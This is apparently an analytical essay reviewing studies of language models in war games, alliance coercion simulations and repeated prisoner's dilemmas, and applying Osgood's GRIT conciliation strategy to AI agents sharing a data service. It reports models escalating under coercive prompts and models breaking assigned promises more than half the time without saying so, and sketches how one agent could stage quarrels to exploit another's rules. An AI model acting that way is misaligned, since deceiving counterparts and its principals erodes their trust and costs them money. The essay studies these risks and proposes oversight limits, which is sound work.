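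However, asking a model to plan de-escalation is close to telling it to de-escalate, so the result mainly shows that the model follows instructions. Elbaum and Panter also note that their game doesn't measure whether a country achieves its aims. A country could therefore score low by making peace skillfully or by losing quietly, as GPT-5.2 did. They conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security work are premature. Ten runs of one small model are weak evidence for that, although they reasonably argue that a model with little safety training is a hard test.

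### A game about Greenland

*Strategic Coercion Within Alliances* (Adl and Williams, 2026) ran a much larger simulation of the American campaign to acquire Greenland from Denmark. Eight models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, played the United States, Denmark, Greenland, NATO, Russia and Canada for five rounds. Four of the eight available actions, including economic pressure and military posturing, were escalatory. The others were a direct offer, an appeal to an institution, an appeal to values and a concession.

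With a neutral prompt in English, the models escalated in only 10.7 percent of rounds. They mostly chose ordinary diplomacy when it was available, without being asked to be conciliatory. When the prompt presented an American takeover as a real possibility, the rate rose to 28.6 percent, and all eight models became more escalatory. The increase was about twelve times as large for Kimi K2.6, a Chinese model, as for Claude Opus 4.7. The rates combine all six roles, so part of the rise may come from Denmark and Greenland resisting.

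A third prompt stressed international law and Greenland's right to decide its own future, and models given it escalated in 10.9 percent of rounds. Adl and Williams take this as evidence that legal norms can offset coercion. But they list the legal and coercive prompts as separate conditions, so the comparison shows only that models escalate about as often with a legal prompt as with a neutral one. A fourth condition, which mixed the framings, would be a better test of whether law restrains a model already prompted to consider coercion.

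Games that began with military posturing tended to escalate further, while games that began with offers tended to stay cooperative. Osgood would have expected this, but it is weak evidence that the opening offers caused the cooperation, because a prompt that leads a model to open aggressively will probably lead it to continue aggressively.

The records also have serious flaws. Adl and Williams label 387 of the 2,572 English games, about 15 percent, as mock or uncertain. A stand-in program, not a language model, produced the mock games. When a call to a model failed, their software recorded a cooperative offer, which makes the games look more peaceful than they were. If the mock and uncertain games are spread evenly across the prompts, they are too few to explain the whole 18-point rise under the coercive prompt. The report of 58 games in which the United States obtained concessions without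 coercion is less reliable, because 49 of them come from the Danish and Chinese versions, in which no game could be confirmed as the work of a real model.

### From a simulated leader to a working agent

A model told to play a leader "prone to dramatic gestures" will write what such a leader might do, so Adl and Williams treat their estimates as describing a model in a particular role, not the model in general. An agent that buys supplies for a company has a different role, and its errors cost somebody money. A high rate of nuclear strikes in a game is therefore no basis for predicting how the same model would handle a dispute with a supplier.

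Sensitivity to the prompt is more likely to carry over to working agents, because they also take their roles from written instructions. An owner who tells a purchasing agent never to look weak has put it in a situation like the alliance scenario. In all three later simulations, the models' behavior changed greatly when the wording or circumstances changed. Those models ranged from a small free one to the leading products of several companies.

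Elbaum and Panter write that American national security agencies have begun to use language models as advisers, and give the example of a staff officer who asks for ways to deter Russia. If the model never listed a conciliatory step, it would narrow officials' choices before they had considered one. The eight unused options are a reason to check whether models leave out such steps when advising, but they don't show that this happens, because an adviser drawing up a list is not trying to win territory.

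Payne's tournament also had no human players, and people facing the same rules and prompts might have ignored the same eight options. He cites a 2024 comparison by Max Lamparth and colleagues, in which models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. That comparison used a different game and older models.

Models also change quickly. Payne's tournament used a version of Claude Sonnet 4 from May 2025, and by May 2026 the Greenland game was using later models from the same three companies. Claude Sonnet 4 won every open-ended game against the other models in the tournament by escalating, but Claude Opus 4.7 was the least escalatory model in the Greenland game. The newer model, the different rules or both could explain the difference, so neither result establishes whether Claude models in general tend to escalate.

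Lindskold gave students an opponent that announced a series of concessions and kept its word. None of these four studies did the same with a model, or asked a model to keep making such concessions when the other side did not respond. A fair test of GRIT would need small concessions in several areas and a prompt that does not tell the model that concessions look weak. Most importantly, both sides would need something to gain from mutual restraint, as they do when models play the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

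## Conciliatory strategies for AI agents that deal with each other repeatedly

One of the earliest results from language models playing the repeated prisoner's dilemma looks bad for GRIT. In *Playing repeated games with Large Language Models*, Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2023) had OpenAI's GPT-4 play ten rounds against a scripted opponent that defected in the first round and cooperated in the other nine. GPT-4 never cooperated again after the first round.

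GPT-4 may simply have been playing well. The game had a known length of ten rounds, and game theory recommends constant defection in such a game. When the researchers told GPT-4 that the other player would defect once and then cooperate, it defected in all ten rounds, which maximized its points. When they told it instead that the other player sometimes made mistakes, it began cooperating again in round 3. This gave GPT-4 a harmless explanation for the first defection, much as Osgood wanted an announcement to give the responder a friendly explanation for a concession.

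### From GPT-4 to the models of 2026

Later experiments gave mixed results. In *GPT in Game Theory Experiments* (2023), two GPT players told to care about fairness cooperated almost all the time over five rounds. Cooperation fell below 20 percent when a fair player met a selfish one, and neither kind was likely to cooperate again once both had defected. In *Nicer Than Humans* (2024), Llama 2, Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 cooperated more than people usually do.

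In *SODE*, Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026) had small open-weight models play thirty rounds against scripted opponents, some generous and some designed to take more than their share. Models trained mainly to follow instructions often kept cooperating with an opponent that exploited them. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, tended to take the immediate gain and let cooperation collapse. A brief reminder to maximize the total over all rounds made several of the reasoning models reciprocate more. In GRIT, a model that keeps cooperating when exploited would make a poor initiator because it would go on making concessions, and a model that takes the immediate gain would make a poor responder.

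The newest results are more encouraging. In *From Apology to Action*, Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues (2026) tested four commercial models between August and October 2026. They told two copies of the same model what each had done in the round just finished. Each copy decided whether to apologize, both saw the messages, and both then chose their next move. The table gives the share of cases in which each copy cooperated after the first copy apologized.

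| Model | After both had defected: apologizer / other | After only the apologizer had defected: apologizer / other |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 100% / 100% | 96% / 66% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% / 100% | 99% / 46% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 79% / 87% | 73% / 76% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 49% / 50% | 48% / 21% |

GRIT is supposed to begin from mutual defection, and two of these models left that state almost every time. But the design made this easier, because the conflict was one or two rounds old, the models only read a description of it, and the prompt offered an apology as an option. The trial also ended after the next move, so it doesn't show whether the peace would have lasted. The right-hand column better shows how a wronged party reacts, and there Gemini's copies cooperated less than half the time with a partner that had apologized.

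Claude's behavior also bears on Osgood's ninth rule, which is about persisting when the other side does not reciprocate. In some trials, the prompt also described an earlier round. After mutual defection, Claude apologized about 98 percent of the time if both sides had apologized in that earlier round, but only 42 percent of the time if only Claude had. GPT-5.5 and Gemini apologized almost every time in either case. An unanswered gesture seems to make some models less likely to offer another.

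In a second experiment, an apologizing agent could also take over some of the other agent's penalty points, which makes the apology a costly signal. GPT-5.5 took over points in 29 of the 30 cases in which it alone had defected and Gemini in 8, and mutual cooperation followed every time. For Claude, mutual cooperation followed only 3 of the 14 apologies in which it took over points, compared with 9 of the 16 in which it didn't. Mistral took over points in all 30 of its apologies, and mutual cooperation followed 1. Behavior after the same act thus varied widely between models, but the agents chose when to take over points, so we can't tell from these figures whether doing so affected cooperation.

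Small details of such experiments can matter a lot. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) reruns a ten-round prisoner's dilemma while varying the persona, the instructions and the format of the history shown to the model. If the software can't read a model's answer after one retry, it records a defection. *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026) describes the same rule. This rule is sensible in a laboratory, but an agent built the same way would defect whenever its software still couldn't read the model's reply after a retry.

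### What one sentence can do

In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (September 2026), Lorè, Zhu and Heydari reported the largest test of messages between models. They used four open-weight models of 7 to 9 billion parameters, small by current standards, and four ten-round games, including the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. In half the matches, each agent wrote a non-binding one-sentence message before every move, and both agents saw both messages before choosing. They ran 100 matches for each combination of model, game, setting (business or international relations, for instance) and treatment, 19,200 in all.

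| | No messages | Messages |
|---|---|---|
| Moves that differed from the agent's previous move, all four games | 63.8% | 18.9% |
| Cooperative moves, prisoner's dilemma | 58.6% | 82.1% |
| Both cooperated, prisoner's dilemma | 42.2% | 72.3% |
| Both defected, prisoner's dilemma | 25.1% | 8.2% |
| Points per agent per round, prisoner's dilemma | 2.34 | 2.74 |

The messages looked effective partly because two of the models behaved strangely without them. Across the four games, more than 90 percent of Qwen's players switched moves in every round, even in a game where one move was always better. With messages, this switching stopped, and Qwen's cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma rose from 44 to 91 percent. Falcon and Gemma, which already cooperated about 70 percent of the time, gained around 10 points each. The agents also met as strangers with no earlier conflict, so the experiment shows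 that messages can keep agents cooperating, but not that they can restore cooperation.

A follow-up study comes closer to the situation of an initiator. Lorè and colleagues fixed the partner's last move and varied whether the partner's next sentence promised mutual benefit or self-interest. When the partner had just cooperated, the friendly sentence made Gemma's next moves about 12 percentage points steadier than the selfish one did. When the partner had just defected, it made them about 24 points less steady. Steadiness isn't the same as cooperation, but the sentence's effect on the models evidently depended on the partner's last move.

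*Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) includes something closer to a conciliatory step, because players choose an amount instead of one of two moves. Each player earns less as the other takes more. The profit formula implies that the pair earns most when each takes 3.75, while selfish players would settle at 5 each. In round 6 the experimenters raised the opponent's amount to 5.625, and the model responded with 5. In round 7 they cut the opponent's amount to 2.5, well below the cooperative amount, and the model went straight back to 3.75. The concession worked, but the conflict had lasted only one round.

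### The study with a GRIT instruction

*ALSO* (Li, Yi and colleagues, May 2026) gave language models an instruction that names GRIT. The agents held conversations of up to twenty turns in Sotopia, a collection of 90 two-person scenarios in which each side has a private goal, such as ending a houseguest's stay. Before each turn, an algorithm chose one of twelve short instructions and added it to the agent's character description. Another model scored every turn, and the algorithm learned to favor instructions it expected to score well.

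The tenth instruction credits Osgood's 1962 book. It tells an agent in a deadlock to "announce and execute a small, unilateral conciliatory step", to invite reciprocation without demanding it, and to cooperate more if the other side responds. Other instructions in the set call for tit for tat, pressure based on an alternative deal, and trades across issues.

On the 14 hardest scenarios, the full system raised the average overall score from 3.02 to 3.53, and the score for the relationship between the speakers, on a scale from −5 to 5, from 1.32 to 2.43. But the paper doesn't isolate the effect of the GRIT instruction, because Li and colleagues removed parts of the algorithm one at a time and varied the number of strategy families, but never removed just one instruction. A chart seems to show an average reward of 3.90 for GRIT, from 58 cases, compared with 3.79 for no strategy and 4.00 for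 the two best instructions. The algorithm decided when to use each one, so GRIT may have been used in easier or harder conversations than the others.

Their main example is no clearer. In a dispute over the houseguest, they credit GRIT with drawing out a concession in the eighth turn. But the instruction they print for that part of the dialogue is to find arrangements that give each side more of what it values most, which is how they describe trading across issues.

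The larger problem is that ALSO's algorithm could change the instruction at every turn. An agent might announce a concession under GRIT and then be told to threaten to walk away. Most of Osgood's rules are about keeping to one policy for a long time, so ALSO at best tests the effect of a single conciliatory remark.

### How agents differ from governments

Nobody seems to have repeated Lindskold's experiments with language models. Some other experiments are relevant to parts of the question, but whether GRIT would suit AI agents is mostly a matter of argument.

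A shared log is probably the agents' biggest advantage. If two agents use the same service, both can read every change in the settings, so they can't have a dispute like the one over "central storage" after 1991. An agent can also promise a change for 10:00 and make it at exactly 10:00. Both arguments are untested, and there is some evidence against giving a model too much of the log. *The Memory Curse* (2026) reports, in the words of its subtitle, that expanded recall "erodes cooperative intent" in language-model agents. It may be better to let ordinary software check the log and show the model only a short summary.

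Agents can also make promises that a machine can check. Experimenters have tested part of this idea by having agents play through programs that their opponents can read. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), cooperative agents lost only a moderate number of points to agents built to exploit them, which also used feints. Readable promises apparently limit cheating without ending it, perhaps because an agent can replace its program later.

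Agents may also meet hundreds of times in a day. The more rounds are left, the lower the chance of success needed to justify an offer, because a successful offer can bring gains in more rounds. This helps only if the responder also cares about later rounds, and the reasoning models in Jung and colleagues' study often needed a reminder to do so.

The same speed is dangerous in a quarrel. Two agents that answer each other every second could cut off all access before either owner noticed, whereas governments had to hold meetings before acting. No experiment described here measured this, but a fixed waiting time between moves should help.

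Identity is a more awkward problem, and the case here again rests on reasoning rather than direct evidence. The Soviet Union couldn't change its identity, but an AI agent that has used up its partner's patience may be able to return under another name, with no record and a claim to fresh goodwill. Even an agent that keeps its name may run on a different model next month. The four models in Ufeoshi and colleagues' experiments responded very differently to an apology, so goodwill from one model is a poor guide to how its successor will behave.

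An agent gives up almost nothing by sending a message, and there is direct evidence that models break promises. In *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) assigned public announcements to nine models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, then let each choose its action privately. The models departed from the announcement in 56.6 percent of cases, mostly without mentioning in their reasoning that they were breaking a promise. The games lasted one round, so no one could punish a liar. Messages were much more useful in Lorè and colleagues' repeated games, where each agent could soon compare the other's messages with its actions.

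An honest announcement can also be mistaken. In one of Ufeoshi and colleagues' trials, Claude proposed that both sides cooperate from then on by choosing option A, but option A was defection, and both sides chose it. An announcement between agents should therefore state a setting and a time instead of promising cooperation.

Finally, an opponent may learn the initiator's rule. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes learning agents that take into account how their own moves change what the other player learns. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, agents trained in the ordinary way defected continually, while these agents arrived at tit for tat on their own. This result favors an initiator who retaliates. But an agent with the same ability could also learn that its partner always makes concessions after a quarrel, and a short calculation shows how much it would gain from knowing this.

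### Two agents and a shared service

Suppose two companies share a data service, and each runs half the servers. Each company has an agent, A or B, that sets a throttle on the other side's requests, from 0 (all of them go through) to 10 (none do). In every ten-minute round, each point of throttle earns the company that imposes it 1 point, because it keeps computing time for its own users, and takes 2 points from the other company. If both allow full access, both score zero. After a faulty update, both throttles stand at 8, so each side loses 8 points a round. Neither side gains by lowering its throttle alone, so this is a prisoner's dilemma in which each side can move in small steps.

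A could follow these rules.

| Part | A's rule |
|---|---|
| Announcement | One round before the first step, A writes in the shared log: "From 10:00 until at least 11:00 our throttle on you will be 7 instead of 8. This is part of a policy of restoring full access. We invite you to respond in whatever way suits you. If you raise your throttle, we will raise ours by the same amount until you lower it." |
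| Step size | One point until B lowers its throttle, then two points, but never more than three points below B's setting |
| Waiting time | One hour, or six rounds, after each step |
| Hostile act | Ask B whether the rise was a fault. If B hasn't withdrawn it by the next round, raise A's throttle by the same amount, and lower it when B does. |
| Stopping | After three hours in a row without a cut by B, go back to matching B's throttle |

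A promises each setting for only one hour, so it can stop at the end of any hour without breaking a promise. The next table assumes that B ignores the first step and then answers at the end of each hour.

| Hour | A's throttle | B's throttle | A's points per round | B's points per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 8 | 8 | −8 | −8 |
| 1 | 7 | 8 | −9 | −6 |
| 2 | 6 | 8 | −10 | −4 |
| 3 | 4 | 7 | −10 | −1 |
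| 4 | 2 | 5 | −8 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 3 | −6 | 3 |
| 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A does 18 points worse over the first five hours than if the quarrel had continued, but 48 points better in the sixth hour alone. If B had never responded, A's three steps would have lost it 36 points, which 45 minutes of full access would make up for.

The risk comes in hours 4 and 5, when B earns more than it would with full access on both sides. If B had only pretended to reciprocate, it would stop reciprocating then. By holding its throttle at 3, it would collect 3 points a round for three hours, 54 points in all, before A went back to matching it. This illustrates Wheeler's objection, though the three-point limit keeps B's possible gain small.

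Suppose instead that B jumps from 5 to 7 during hour 4. A asks about it, gets no correction, and moves from 2 to 4 in the next round. B gains 2 points in the round when it jumps and loses 2 in each round after that. Because A has only one throttle to adjust, its response also reverses its last concession. If the agents also controlled something else, such as the order in which requests are handled, A could respond and still keep its concessions going, as a measured response requires.

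### Starting quarrels for profit

Suppose both sides have full access, and B has worked out from the log that A's rules call for three unconditional concessions after every quarrel. So B starts a quarrel by raising its throttle to 3.

| Rounds | A's throttle | B's throttle | A's total | B's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 3 | −6 | 3 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 | −3 | −3 |
| 3–8 | 2 | 3 | −24 | −6 |
| 9–14 | 1 | 3 | −30 | 6 |
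| 15–19 | 0 | 3 | −30 | 15 |
| 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All 20 | | | −93 | 15 |

B restores full access in round 20, just before A would stop, and starts another quarrel in round 21. B can fit seven quarrels into a day, and would then gain 105 points while A lost 651. A would see B restore access every time and might count each quarrel as a success for GRIT.

The trick works only with small quarrels. If B raised its throttle to 4 or more, three one-point concessions would not lower A's throttle enough to make up for B's losses in the early rounds, and B would lose points overall. A longer deadlock before A's first concession would also make the trick less effective, since B loses 3 points in each round at 3 and 3. But it would prolong quarrels that begin by accident.

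A more general protection is a lifetime limit on unanswered steps, which A might set at nine. Each step counts toward the limit as soon as A makes it, and comes off the count only if B lowers its throttle and keeps it down for a full day, so a last-minute cut in round 20 doesn't help B. A reaches the limit after three staged quarrels. By then B has gained 45 points and A has lost 279, and B can't increase either figure this way because A now only matches B's throttle. If B raised its throttle to 3 again, it would gain 3 points once and lose 3 in every round afterward.

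The budget hurts A if the fourth quarrel is a genuine accident. A has no steps left, so both throttles stay at 8 and A loses 48 points an hour. Within six hours it has lost more than B ever took from it. A larger budget would let A repair more accidents but would also let a cheat take more. A budget also makes A give up sooner on an honest but slow partner, such as an agent whose owner reviews its settings once a week. Osgood wanted initiators to be most patient with such partners.

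The budget has to apply to the company behind B, or B could collect nine more steps under a new name. A should also keep the budget secret, like any stopping point, although secrecy makes A's promises harder to check. If B can read A's whole program, it can read the budget too, so A should let B verify the current step but not see the rules that will produce the next one.

### Who may concede

When A lowers its throttle, its owner's users wait longer. An agent that follows GRIT therefore gives away something that belongs to its principal, the person or company it acts for, before getting anything in return. None of the experiments above dealt with this, because the players' points did not belong to a principal.

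If the principal has to approve every step, it keeps control but loses the speed that makes repeated offers easy. Without any approval, small concessions can add up unnoticed. The principal can reasonably approve limits in advance, set in points rather than steps, because points correspond to something the company would notice losing. In the example, the principal might let A lose up to 300 points to B over the life of the relationship and require A to ask before exceeding that. The principal should also list what A may never concede, such as access to customers' data, which the company can't take back and which isn't entirely its own to give.

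Retaliation needs limits as well. Raising a throttle in response to B may break a contract or harm users uninvolved in the dispute, and an agent that acts within seconds could do both before anyone objected. A principal could reasonably allow its agent to match a small rise at once but require a person's approval for anything above, say, 5. The hour between steps also gives B's agent time to consult its own principal about how to respond.

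The results of letting an agent decide how much compensation to give would depend on the model. When Mistral alone had defected, it gave compensation in all 30 trials, averaging 3.5 penalty points, but mutual cooperation followed only once. A principal that had given Mistral this authority would have lost 105 points for almost no benefit. With GPT-5.5, the compensation would have been slightly larger, and cooperation would have followed every time.

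Whether a principal's promise is kept also depends on the agent that carries it out. Shi and colleagues assigned the models their announcements, much as a principal might hand an agent a promise to keep, and the models broke more than half of them. The safest arrangement is probably to let the model propose a step and have a simple program, which cannot change the decision, adjust the throttle at the announced time.
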